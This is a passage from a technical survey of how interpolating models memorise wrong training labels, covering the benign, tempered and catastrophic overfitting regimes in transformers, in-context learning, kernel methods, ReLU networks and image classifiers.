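Here, by contrast, the readout stays fixed. It already points along the class signals, as if from earlier training, and gradient descent changes only the weights that determine attention. The model can therefore memorise a label only by choosing among tokens. Each input has a relevant token with the full signal of the true class and a confusing token with a faint signal of the opposite class. The confusing token makes it possible to fit a wrong label. The other tokens contain a faint signal of the true class or no signal, and every token has Gaussian noise added.

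To fit a correct label, the model has to move attention to the relevant token. For a flipped example, all the correctly labelled examples of its class raise attention to the signal they share, while the example's own updates lower attention to its relevant token through its noise. The ratio of the signal effect to the noise effect is about n·SNR².

- If n·SNR² is large, the shared signal wins. At some point in training, the model fits all the correct labels, gives the flipped examples their true labels and predicts fresh inputs well.
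- If n·SNR² is small, memorisation wins. Attention on a flipped example first leaves the relevant token and then settles on the confusing one. The model fits every label, and with enough further training it also predicts well.

The further training can take very long. An example's influence on the updates is proportional to s(1−s), where s is the share of attention on its relevant token, and this shrinks as attention settles. The chosen token's score advantage therefore grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. On a training example, most of that advantage comes from memorised noise. A fresh input has only the signal part, which is n·SNR² times as large as the noise part. Making the signal part large enough takes a number of steps that grows like exp(1/(n·SNR²)), which is about 22,000 when n·SNR² is 0.1.

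Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict well only much later. The theorem establishes good prediction at a particular time step and does not cover training beyond it.

The benign case also needs a very high dimension d. The proof requires SNR² to be at least of order d^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. SNR² can meet this condition and still be well below 1/n only if d is well above n⁴, which is 100 million for 100 examples. Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting when SNR² is well below d^(−1/2), because chance overlaps between noise vectors then outweigh the signal, but they haven't proved it.

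They ran simulations with 20 examples, eight tokens and a fifth of the labels flipped:

| Dimension d | Length of μ | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

All three outcomes appear in the expected order, but n·SNR² is 4 in the benign run, so that run does not test the exponential delay that the theorem predicts for values well below 1.

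Sakamoto and Sato also retrained only the last attention layer of pre-trained image and language models, with a tenth of the labels flipped. On MNIST digits, the training loss stayed at or below 0.03 and test accuracy rose from 88.5 to 91.4 per cent as n grew from 20 to 1,000. On AG-news, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the training loss was zero throughout and accuracy fell from 83.6 to 77.6 per cent. They interpret the AG-news result as harmful overfitting.

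### Wrong labels in the prompt

A transformer can also overfit without any change to its weights. In-context learning uses a prompt that contains labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query, and the model infers the task from the examples. Frei and Vardi (2024) studied what happens when some of the labels in the prompt are wrong, in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*.

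They study a linear transformer, which has no softmax. Its score for a query x is

⟨(ŷ₁x₁ + … + ŷₙxₙ)/n, A·x⟩

where the n examples come from the prompt and A is a matrix learned in pre-training. As in Chatterji and Long's data model, each input is yμ plus noise, but μ points in a new random direction for each task. The average again splits into a signal component, (1 − 2k/n)·μ if k of the labels in the prompt are flipped, and a noise component.

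Here the noise component is part of the predictor that the model builds from the prompt. The matrix A contains nothing from these wrong labels, and each new prompt produces a new noise component.

Pre-training uses only correct labels and strong signals, with ‖μ‖ well above √d. When the number of tasks is proportional to d, gradient descent produces a matrix A with properties similar to those of a multiple of the identity. If A were exactly a multiple of the identity, the model would classify by a plain average of the examples, as leaky ReLU networks do on nearly orthogonal data.

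The model has memorised a label if it returns that label when the example is taken from the prompt and submitted again as the query. Frei and Vardi prove that, with high probability, the model returns the recorded label for every example, including those with flipped labels, if d is much larger than both n and n‖μ‖². It classifies new queries well if √n·‖μ‖² is much larger than √d and n is large. Since γ is about ‖μ‖²/d for weak signals, the model does both when γ lies between 1/√(nd) and 1/n, the same range as for the plain average. Above this range, the model still classifies new queries well but no longer repeats the wrong labels.

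The bound on the clean error includes a term, 2·exp(−cn), that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Most of the labels in a short prompt may happen to be wrong, and increasing the dimension does not change that.

### Experiments with flipped context labels

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained the same linear model with 0 to 40 per cent of the context labels flipped. They measured its recall of those labels and its accuracy on queries with correct labels. They report that both reached 1.0 on validation tasks with 20 examples in 500 dimensions, even when 40 per cent of the context labels were flipped.

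This cannot be true of prompts in which each label is flipped with 40 per cent probability. More than half of the 20 labels would be wrong in 13 per cent of these prompts, and exactly half in another 12 per cent. A prompt with mostly wrong labels looks like a prompt for the opposite task, so no method could average more than about 81 per cent on clean queries. Accuracy on the training tasks did stay below 1.0. The validation prompts most likely had correct labels, in which case these runs do not show benign overfitting.

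Other runs also flipped query labels, so at a flip rate of 20 per cent a perfect classifier would score 80 per cent. In 1,500 dimensions with ‖μ‖ = 8.97, the model recalled 99 per cent of the context labels and scored 80 per cent on queries, which is benign overfitting. With ‖μ‖ = 1.35, recall was 75 per cent and query accuracy about 50 per cent. A plain average would have recalled nearly all the labels at that signal strength, so pre-training probably failed to produce a useful matrix.

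At a flip rate of 30 per cent, the best possible score was 70 per cent. The model scored 68 per cent in 500 dimensions and 63 per cent in 1,000, where μ was slightly longer. The conversion formula for noisy test labels gives clean errors of 5 and 17.5 per cent.

Chandrupatla and colleagues also tested small commercial language models on such tasks, writing the vectors out as text. The models often classified new queries better than they reconstructed context labels. But the reconstruction test hid the label that the model had to reconstruct, so it did not measure memorisation.

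Wrong labels in prompts reduce accuracy in some practical uses. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested commercial models that choose from a list of options for a text, such as the topic of a customer's message. Each prompt included labelled examples similar to the text. When 30 per cent of the examples in the pool had wrong but plausible labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on one model and by an average of 12.6 on six others. Deleting examples lowered accuracy by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them did, so most of the harm came from the wrong labels rather than the loss of correct ones.

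These tests did not measure recall, but Bodner's choice of examples may explain why the labels mattered so much. In Frei and Vardi's model, a new query has almost no overlap with the noise of any one example. Bodner's prompts contained the examples most similar to the query, and a wrong label on one of those has the most influence.

*Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) reports an even more sensitive case. A softmax-attention model with fixed weights had to use the labelled examples in its prompt to infer the threshold separating two classes along a line. Flipping each label with 1 per cent probability produced a large error that did not vanish as the prompt grew longer. Flipping only labels near the threshold did not have this effect.

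## Low-dimensional inputs: error that grows with the share of wrong labels

In every benign case so far, a new input had almost no overlap with the input noise of any training example. This is no longer true when inputs have few dimensions and the training set is large. According to the survey *Deep learning* (2021), the typical distance from a new input to the nearest of n training inputs in d dimensions shrinks like n^(−1/d). With a million examples, this distance is a millionth of the range of the data in one dimension and a thousandth in two, but about a quarter in ten dimensions and 87 per cent in a hundred. In one or two dimensions, a new input therefore lies very close to several training examples, some of which may have wrong labels.

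There is also no separate signal direction here. The noise component is the set of regions around mislabelled examples where the model predicts the wrong class. If the model is right everywhere else, the clean test error is the share of inputs that fall in these regions. Each region usually shrinks as n grows, but the number of regions increases, so the error depends on their total volume.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

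The one-nearest-neighbour rule, the earlier example of tempered overfitting, has a clean error of p and an error of 2p(1−p) on noisy test labels. It copies the label of the closest training example, so each of the n examples sets the label for a cell of the input space, which covers 1/n of the inputs on average. About pn of the cells have a wrong label, so together they cover a share p of the inputs, however large n is.

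All interpolating methods must memorise the same wrong labels. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that they all store the same amount of label noise, 0.47 bits per example at p = 0.1. They differ in how much of this noise affects their predictions on fresh inputs. Nikolaou measures this by the entropy, in bits, of the prediction at a given input across randomly drawn training sets. The entropy is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction. For the nearest-neighbour rule it approaches the full label noise, because each prediction is in effect a fresh noisy label.

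The table shows Nikolaou's results for 4,096 training examples. Each input has one informative feature, which takes eight values, and 16 irrelevant binary features. Labels flip with probability 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the informative feature. All five methods fit 99.9 per cent of the training labels.

| Method | Variation of fresh predictions (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
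| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Nikolaou constructed the first method for this example. It returns the recorded label if the input is in the training set, and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative feature. The wrong regions are therefore single points. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than one fresh input in a hundred matches a training example.

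### Weighted votes that still interpolate

A vote among the three nearest neighbours lowers the clean error from p to 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.028 at p = 0.1, but it no longer fits every training label. A weighted vote can do both. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, study the rule that predicts the sign of

Σᵢ ŷᵢ / ‖x − xᵢ‖^β

An example's weight becomes infinite as x approaches it, so the rule interpolates for every β > 0. In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest example grows like i^(1/d), so its weight falls like i^(−β/d). How the rule overfits depends on whether β is above, equal to or below d.

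- If β is above d, the weights have a finite sum and a few close neighbours decide the prediction. At β = 2d, with evenly growing distances, the nearest example has 61 per cent of the total weight and outvotes all the others together. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the clean error is at most about p, up to logarithmic factors, and at least a constant times a power of p (p⁴ at β = 2d). This is tempered overfitting.
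- If β equals d, the weights fall like 1/i and their sum grows like log n. The correct labels nearby eventually outweigh any single wrong one, and overfitting is benign, as Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998.
- If β is below d, distant examples dominate. At β = d/2, the nearest 1 per cent of the training set has only 10 per cent of the weight. A small region of one class inside a large region of the other can then get the wrong prediction even when almost no labels are wrong.

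Barzilai and colleagues call the last case catastrophic because, for some true functions, the error stays above a constant that does not depend on p. Mallinar and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the error to be as bad as guessing.

The benign case is fragile, and the error falls slowly as the number of training examples, n, grows. When the true label is the same everywhere nearby, a mislabelled example determines the prediction only in a ball that covers about 1/((1−2p)·n·ln n) of the inputs, where p is the share of wrong labels. The pn mislabelled examples together give a clean error of roughly p/((1−2p)·ln n). At p = 0.1, this is 0.018 for a thousand examples and still 0.009 for a million.

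### ReLU networks on a line

A trained network has no explicit rule for weighting neighbours, so it is harder to see how far the effect of a wrong label spreads. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, worked this out for the simplest task, in which the true label is always +1 and each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. The network has two layers of weights and ordinary ReLU neurons with bias terms, and fits every training label. When it is trained on the logistic loss, its weights converge in direction to a solution of the KKT conditions for maximising the margin, as in the leaky ReLU networks discussed earlier.

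For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, every such solution provably has an expected clean error between cp⁵ and C√p, where p is the share of wrong labels and c and C are constants. These bounds hold for any number of neurons, provided the network can fit the data.

The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring examples that all have the wrong label. If the network's output rose to zero or above in each of the four gaps between them, it would have to fall and rise again around each of the three middle examples, because it must be −1 or lower at every example. Its slope would then increase in three separate places. But Safran and colleagues had shown that the slope can increase in at most two places within a run of negative labels. The output is therefore negative throughout at least one gap, and the network misclassifies every new input there. Five given neighbours all have wrong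 labels with probability p⁵, and most gaps have a length of order 1/n, so the total length of the wrong regions is at least of order p⁵.

For the upper bound, Kornowski and colleagues count how often the recorded label changes between neighbours. The expected number of changes is 2(n−1)p(1−p), or about 180 for 1,000 examples at p = 0.1. A network with about one neuron per change can fit the data. Another theorem of Safran and colleagues then implies that every solution of the KKT conditions belongs to a class whose capacity is proportional to the number of changes, even if the network has far more neurons. Standard learning theory bounds the error of an interpolating model by √(capacity/n), which is of order √p here.

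At p = 0.1, p⁵ is 0.00001 and √p is 0.32, so the two bounds barely constrain the error. Kornowski and colleagues get a much narrower range for solutions that are local optima, meaning that no small change to the weights reduces their norm while keeping every margin at 1 or more. Suppose a single mislabelled example has correctly labelled neighbours on both sides. At a local optimum, the output must rise in a straight line from −1 at this example to +1 at its right-hand neighbour, because any other shape would allow weights with a smaller norm. The line crosses zero halfway, so the network misclassifies the half of the gap nearer the mislabelled example, exactly as the nearest-neighbour rule does.

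A new input lands in a gap of this kind with probability p(1−p)², so the expected clean error is at least half that. Between two correctly labelled neighbours, a local optimum never outputs a negative value, so errors can occur only in the remaining gaps, which cover a share of at most 2p. At p = 0.1, the expected error is between about 0.04 and 0.19. The wrong regions therefore grow in proportion to p, and more data does not remove them.

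### From one dimension to many

The same task gives benign overfitting in high dimensions. Kornowski and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere and require the input dimension d to be at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, where n is the training set size. For fixed n, the clean error then falls exponentially as d grows. The theorem assumes that the share of wrong labels p is below a constant and that the squared length of the weights is within a factor of order 1/√p of the smallest possible.

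Here the bias terms act as the signal component. They let the network produce a positive output whatever the input, which is the true pattern in this task. The proof compares two ways to fit the labels. Without a large positive offset, the network has to memorise every correct label separately, because the inputs are nearly at right angles, and its squared weight length is of order n. With the offset, it only has to memorise the pn wrong labels, and its squared weight length is of order pn. When p is small, the second way needs much shorter weights, so a network with nearly the shortest weights must use it. A new input hardly overlaps with the memorised examples and gets the positive offset.

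A second theorem drops the assumption about weight length, but its other conditions are much stricter. It holds the output weights fixed and, for a network of N neurons, requires p to be at most of order 1/N² and d to be at least of order n⁴N⁴.

Without bias terms, overfitting can be catastrophic. In a network with two neurons and one flipped label, one neuron must subtract from the output to fit that label. Only the other can make the output positive, and without a bias it is active on just half of the sphere, so the clean error is at least one half. In wide networks, if the training inputs are exactly orthogonal and k labels are flipped, some solution of the KKT conditions has an error of at least 1/2 − 2^(−k), although gradient descent may not reach it.

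Kornowski and colleagues also state that any network of N neurons without biases has an error of at least 2^(−N), but this cannot be true in general. Two neurons with opposite weight vectors that both add to the output give |⟨w, x⟩|, which is positive for almost every input. If w is at right angles to the inputs with flipped labels, a third neuron that subtracts a tiny amount can fit those labels with hardly any effect elsewhere. Such a fit has very small margins relative to the length of its weights, so margin maximisation is unlikely to find it.

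Only experiments cover the range between one dimension and n² dimensions. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the constant-label task in ten dimensions, with up to 360,000 examples, and found a clean error almost equal to p. Kornowski and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 and 2,000 examples in various dimensions. As d grew relative to n, the error changed gradually from nearly linear in p to nearly zero, and it was close to zero in far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. Networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same curves, which suggests that the second theorem's dependence on N is an artifact of the proof. Adding a third layer also made little difference.

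When p was close to one half, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions. Some of this error is unavoidable, since at p = 0.5 the labels contain no information about the true class.

For regression, *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the risk of neural networks when an adversary may alter any subset of the labels by a bounded amount. The bound levels off at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels, though the actual risk may be lower.

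### Kernel regression and its spectrum

Kernel regression makes it possible to calculate how much harm the noise does. The method predicts with a weighted sum of functions K(x, xᵢ), one centred on each training example. Without regularisation, it chooses the weights so that the sum passes through every label. This is the same as minimum-norm linear regression on a long, usually infinite, list of features computed from the input. The variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of these features form the kernel's spectrum. Mallinar and colleagues found that the type of overfitting depends on how fast the spectrum falls:

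| Spectrum | Overfitting | Limit of the excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·log^α i), with α > 1 | benign | 0 | no well-known kernel |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | tempered | (α−1)σ² | Laplace kernel |
| i^(−log i) or faster | catastrophic | infinite | Gaussian kernel |

The middle row follows from the approximation used earlier for linear regression, in which label noise adds σ²D/(n−D) to the excess risk, where D is the sum of the squared shares λᵢ/(λᵢ+h). For a power law and large n, replacing sums with integrals gives D = (1 − 1/α)n, so noise adds (α−1)σ². With α = 1.5, the added risk is half the label noise variance, however many examples there are.

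The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x−x′‖/w) for a fixed width w, has α = 1 + 1/d in d dimensions, which gives an excess risk of σ²/d. The neural tangent kernel, which describes extremely wide ReLU networks whose weights barely change during training, has the same exponent on a sphere. Both come closer to benign overfitting as the dimension rises, but neither reaches it in any fixed dimension. With the Gaussian kernel, the risk still diverges in higher dimensions, but in simulations by Mallinar and colleagues it began to diverge at larger n when d was larger.

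*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) restates the boundary in terms of the effective rank r_j from linear regression. Overfitting is catastrophic exactly when j/r_j grows without limit. This ratio converges to α − 1, the value in the table, for a power law, but grows without limit for an exponential spectrum because r_j stays bounded.

These calculations treat the features as independent Gaussian variables, although they are all functions of the same few coordinates. In one dimension, for example, the Laplace kernel's prediction approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points as n grows. At a fraction u of the way between two points, the prediction contains noise of variance (u² + (1−u)²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3. The formula gives σ², so it identifies the right regime but overstates the excess risk by half.

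In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024), Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues proved part of the classification for independent features that have thin tails but need not be Gaussian. The excess risk stays between two positive constants under a polynomial spectrum, but grows at least in proportion to n under an exponential one. They also found that dependent features can behave differently, and they warn against relying on the Gaussian assumption for real kernels. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) uses Fourier series to prove that, for a broad set of kernels, the noise adds at least a constant times σ² to the error, whatever the true function is.

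### Spikes between training points

In regression, errors also vary in size, so the height of the noise component matters as well as its width. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied the two-layer ReLU network that fits all n noisy labels with the smallest weights, for inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Connecting neighbouring points by straight lines gives tempered overfitting, because the prediction never leaves the range of the two nearest labels. The smallest-weight network is also piecewise linear, but it uses fewer pieces. In some gaps it extends the lines from both sides until they meet, which produces a spike above or below the data. The spike's height is roughly the size of the label noise times the length of the gap, divided by the length of the longer neighbouring gap. If both neighbouring gaps are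 a hundredth as long as the gap between them, the spike is about a hundred times as high as a typical label error.

Whether this is catastrophic depends on how one measures error. Joshi and colleagues average the absolute error raised to a power q.

- For q from 1 up to but not including 2, overfitting is tempered with high probability. The error is at most a constant times 1/(2−q) times the error of the true function on noisy labels.
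- For q = 2, the usual squared error, and for any larger q, the error grows without bound.

The threshold comes from the spacing of the inputs. The chance that the gaps on both sides of an input are shorter than a small fraction t of the typical gap is of order t², and the resulting spike contributes an error of order t^(−q). The average of t^(−q) is finite only if q is below 2. At q = 2 the average diverges, but this estimate suggests that the mean squared error grows only like log n, so a practitioner with a few thousand examples might not recognise the overfitting as catastrophic.

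Even at q = 1, the expected error over all training sets is infinite. At each end of the interval, the network continues the line through the two nearest training points, which can be arbitrarily steep if those points are close together. Mallinar and colleagues define their regimes by expected error, so they would call this catastrophic, even though almost every large training set gives a moderate error.

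If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, the spikes at most double the height of the fit, and overfitting is tempered for every q. So noisy labels cause unbounded error only when some inputs also happen to lie very close together. In classification, only the sign of the output counts, so the height of a spike has no effect. This is why the networks studied by Kornowski and colleagues never overfit catastrophically on one-dimensional inputs.

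### Why smoothness does not help

One might hope that a smoother fit would confine each wrong label to a smaller region. In their 2026 paper on Sobolev spaces, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that it does not. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order m, using integrals of their absolute values raised to a power q. The theorem covers every function that fits all the labels and whose norm is at most A times the smallest possible. With high probability, for large n, its excess risk is at least

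C·A^(−qd/(mq−d))

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on n.

The main condition is that m lies between d/q and 1.5d/q. For q = 2, m can be 2 in three dimensions and 6 or 7 in ten, but no whole number meets the condition in one or two dimensions. The inputs must also fill a bounded region with a density between two positive constants. The labels must be noisy everywhere but rarely extreme, and the best possible predictor must be smooth. The result applies to most regression losses but not to classification.

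The proof counts volumes, as in the nearest-neighbour example.

1. One can fit the data by placing a separate bump at each training point, narrow enough not to touch the others. This puts an upper limit on the smallest possible norm.
2. A constant share of the points have labels far from the best prediction and no other training point within a distance of order n^(−1/d).
3. Near such a point, a function can return to the correct value quickly only by having large derivatives. The limit on the norm allows this at no more than half of these points.
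4. Around each remaining point, the function stays wrong in a ball with a volume of order 1/n. The number of such points is of order n, so the total volume does not shrink.

The upper limit on m probably comes from the first step. Points that happen to be close together need very narrow bumps, and the variance of the penalty on these bumps is infinite when m is above 1.5d/q.

Earlier impossibility results covered special cases with q = 2. Rakhlin and Zhai proved one for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, and Buchholz extended it to m between d/2 and 3d/4. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite an exception: Haas and colleagues showed that kernel regression can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension with an appropriate kernel bandwidth. The lower bound allows exceptions because it weakens as A grows. For m = 2, q = 2 and d = 3, doubling A divides the bound by 64. Within the theorem's range,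 an interpolating fit can approach the best possible risk only if its norm grows without limit relative to the smallest interpolating norm, as happens when the fit has an ever narrower spike at each noisy label.

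## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Photographs fall between the high-dimensional and low-dimensional cases that theory covers. CIFAR-10 has too many training images for the high-dimensional theorems to apply, and its images have too many dimensions for a new one to lie very close to a training image. Researchers therefore use experiments to test whether networks overfit benignly on such data. They flip some of the training labels, train a network until it fits them, and measure its error on test images with correct labels.

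### Noise profiles

Mallinar and colleagues plot clean test error against the share p of flipped training labels, and define the noise profile as the limit of this curve as the number of training examples n goes to infinity. In practice, they draw one curve for each of several training set sizes and look at where the curves settle. The curves fall to zero at every p below one half if overfitting is benign, and settle above zero if it is tempered.

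Their main experiment, from 2022, used a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with at most 40,000 training images. The animal class contained birds, cats, deer and dogs, and the vehicle class contained aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. They flipped between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels and trained a Wide ResNet 28×10 for 60 epochs, or passes through the data. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block. This one has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. They used no weight decay or dropout, so that the network could fit the wrong labels. They averaged the results over three runs.

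Test error rose with the flip rate, and it levelled off above zero as the number of training images grew. Mallinar and colleagues report that, for classification, their plots of clean error against flip rate all seem to approach straight lines with a slope of one, so flipping another 10 per cent of the labels adds about ten percentage points to the clean error.

With two classes, the ends of a profile are nearly fixed in advance. The error is small when all labels are correct, and it is one half when half are wrong, because the labels then contain no information. A straight profile must therefore have a slope close to one, so the informative result is that the profile is straight. A vote among three nearest neighbours has the same end points but a curved profile. The networks behaved more like the one-nearest-neighbour rule, whose profile is a straight line.

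Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered profiles on the ten-class version of CIFAR-10. They found them again on another image collection, using a 19-layer network without shortcut connections and one run per setting. In 2026, *Deep lifts* still cites their result as the typical outcome for interpolating models.

However, results from finite training sets cannot establish what happens in the limit. The error of the benign weighted vote described in the previous section falls like 1/ln n. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 examples would lower it by only 13 per cent, so its profile could easily be mistaken for a tempered one. But at these sizes and p = 0.1, its error is already close to 0.01, about a tenth of the networks' error. If such networks do overfit benignly in the limit, most of the decline in their error must happen beyond the sizes tested.

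Catastrophic overfitting can also be mistaken for tempered overfitting. Regression with a Gaussian kernel is catastrophic as the number of examples goes to infinity, but its profile on the 60,000 MNIST digits looks tempered. On artificial data in about a thousand dimensions, it showed no catastrophic behaviour even with a million examples.

### Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels

The 2022 experiments also compared networks trained to a perfect fit with networks stopped early, at an epoch Mallinar and colleagues chose by cross-validation. The task was to tell zeros from ones in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. As the training set grew, the test error of the networks stopped early approached zero, even when a sizeable share of the labels were wrong. The test error of the networks trained to a perfect fit quickly levelled off at a value that rose roughly linearly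 with the share of wrong labels. A smaller network that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even showed the same contrast between one epoch of training and a perfect fit.

They describe the stopped networks as benign, but these networks do not interpolate, so in the terms used here the networks have avoided overfitting. Their low error shows only that a network learns the true pattern before it memorises the wrong labels.

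A regression experiment shows when the change happens. Every label was 1 plus noise of variance 1, so no method could have an expected squared error below 1 on fresh noisy labels. Early in training, the network's test error fell almost to 1. Once its training error dropped below 1, the network could reduce it further only by fitting the noise, and test error rose until it levelled off above 1.

Individual wrong labels go through similar stages. *Planning to Learn* (2026) flipped 30 per cent of the MNIST training labels and tracked the average probability that the network gave to these wrong labels. Under the usual cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes), this probability dipped early and then rose for the rest of training.

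### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, compared two networks trained on the original labels. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, until it fitted the training set, and a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. On CIFAR-10, the loss on held-out images did not rise as the network fitted more of its training data. On ImageNet, the network performed best midway through training, and its held-out loss rose afterwards.

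They call the first case benign and the second not. Their criterion requires that held-out performance not drop while the network fits more training examples. They chose it because one cannot check a limit on a finite data set. It uses the best epoch in place of the best possible classifier, so it misses any harm that wrong labels have done by that epoch. The comparison also relies on loss, which can rise even if the number of mistakes does not, because the network can become more confident in the mistakes it already makes.

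Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to label noise combined with the ratio of parameters to examples. ImageNet contains mislabelled images and images that fit several labels. Their networks have roughly ten million parameters, or about 8 per image for ImageNet's 1.2 million images and about 200 per image for CIFAR-10.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier on data of the form yμ plus Gaussian noise, with d = rn for a fixed ratio r above 1. If labels flip with probability p, the max-margin classifier has a clean error of at least

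min{Φ(−2), (p/(cr))·exp(−cr/p)}

with high probability, where c is a constant. This bound does not shrink as n grows. With correct labels and a strong enough signal, the error goes to zero. Since r/p is about d/k, this is the limit that wrong labels also set for linear classifiers with strong signals.

Wen and colleagues tested the explanation in two experiments on CIFAR-10. In the first, they flipped 10 to 60 per cent of the labels and trained a ResNet18. Held-out accuracy rose during training and then fell sharply, more steeply when more labels were wrong. In the second, they flipped 20 per cent of the labels and varied the width of a 16-layer Wide ResNet by a factor of four. The best accuracy during training hardly depended on width. The final accuracy increased with width, most steeply among the narrowest networks, so wider networks lost less accuracy by memorising the wrong labels.

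The second experiment supports the idea that the number of parameters per image matters, but the first shows that a high number is not enough to make overfitting benign. The ResNet18 lost accuracy once some labels were wrong, even though it has more parameters per image than the widest network in the second experiment, which has about 54 per image. Label noise alone might therefore explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

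It is also uncertain whether the theorem applies to networks. A linear classifier gains parameters only when its inputs gain dimensions, and the added dimensions reduce the overlap between a new input and the memorised noise. Widening a network adds parameters without changing its inputs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how the two parameter counts correspond.

### Larger networks that do not get worse

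In the 2026 experiments of *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, larger convolutional networks performed best once they had fitted all the wrong labels. The training set had 2,800 images of cats and 2,800 of dogs with their original labels, and 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The test set had 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per training image. In a network with fixed random filters and in a two-layer convolutional network, test error eventually rose as the network fitted the car labels. In the larger networks with four or more layers, test error barely rose after the network had fitted all the car labels.

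Cars make this an easy test because the images with memorised labels are unlike any in the test set. A control experiment therefore put the random labels on 1,400 images of cats and dogs instead. Half of such labels are correct by chance, so only about 10 per cent of all the labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest error after fitting all the random labels, although for some the error then rose visibly.

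These results are compatible with tempered overfitting, because the curves follow a single network through training, whereas a noise profile compares networks trained at different flip rates. Wrong labels can raise a network's error throughout training even if the error does not rise further once the network has memorised them. The final error varied substantially when the share of randomly labelled cars ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. Some of that variation must come from having fewer correctly labelled cats and dogs at the higher shares.

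The 2026 results are harder to reconcile with the sharp fall that Wen and colleagues saw in their ResNet18. They used ten classes, 50,000 images and weight decay, while the 2026 experiments used two classes, fewer than 10,000 images and no weight decay. Neither set of experiments shows which of these differences matters.

### Test loss that falls a second time

In some networks, test performance gets worse as training fits the wrong labels and then improves again, which is called epoch-wise double descent. Wen and colleagues also saw it in their experiment on width. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, looked inside three fully connected networks while it happened. They gave 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained the networks for 100,000 epochs or more.

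To see which layers represent correctly labelled and mislabelled training images differently, they took all the images of one true class, such as frogs. In each hidden layer, they averaged the activations of the correctly labelled frogs and of the mislabelled ones, then computed the cosine of the angle between the two averages. In the two deeper networks, the averages separated clearly, most strongly in the layers nearest the output. The separation began when the loss on the wrong labels started to fall steeply.

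| Hidden layers | Learns only correct labels until epoch | Separation begins around epoch | Test loss after that first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 1,000 | rises, then falls from epoch 7,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | stays roughly level |
| 2 | 300 | 30,000 (weaker) | rises |

All three networks eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well. Kubo and colleagues describe the deepest network's final state as benign overfitting because its test loss fell again after it had fitted the wrong labels well. Such a fall is a much weaker condition than a clean test error near zero. It shows that late training can undo some of the harm from fitting wrong labels, but not how much harm remains compared with training on correct labels.

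Separation alone cannot explain the second fall, because the network with four hidden layers separated the images about as well without having one. In both deeper networks, misclassified test images had activations similar to those of mislabelled training images, and correctly classified test images had activations similar to those of correctly labelled training images. Kubo and colleagues infer that the network has formed two pathways. Some of this resemblance is unavoidable in the last layers, though, because the network outputs a class other than the true one for both misclassified and mislabelled images.

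They also found a single neuron in the second hidden layer of the deepest network whose activation grew to more than ten times the typical size as the test loss began to fall. Its activation depended on the image's true class, not the wrong label. They suggest that this neuron compresses the common patterns into a small part of the network and leaves the rest free to memorise. Similar neurons appeared late in training in the other two networks, but without a second fall in test loss.

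### Harm in the output and memory in the hidden layers

Test error measures how memorised labels affect predictions on new images, but it does not show where the noise component is in the weights. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, looked for the effect layer by layer. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. For each of 2,000 test images, they found the nearest neighbour in one network's activations, then checked how near that neighbour was in another network's activations.

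In very wide networks, the hidden activations arranged the test images in almost the same way whether or not a moderate share of the training labels was wrong. The ten output scores were not this similar, even between networks trained on the same wrong labels from different starting weights. Umar and colleagues conclude that label noise mainly degrades the last layer.

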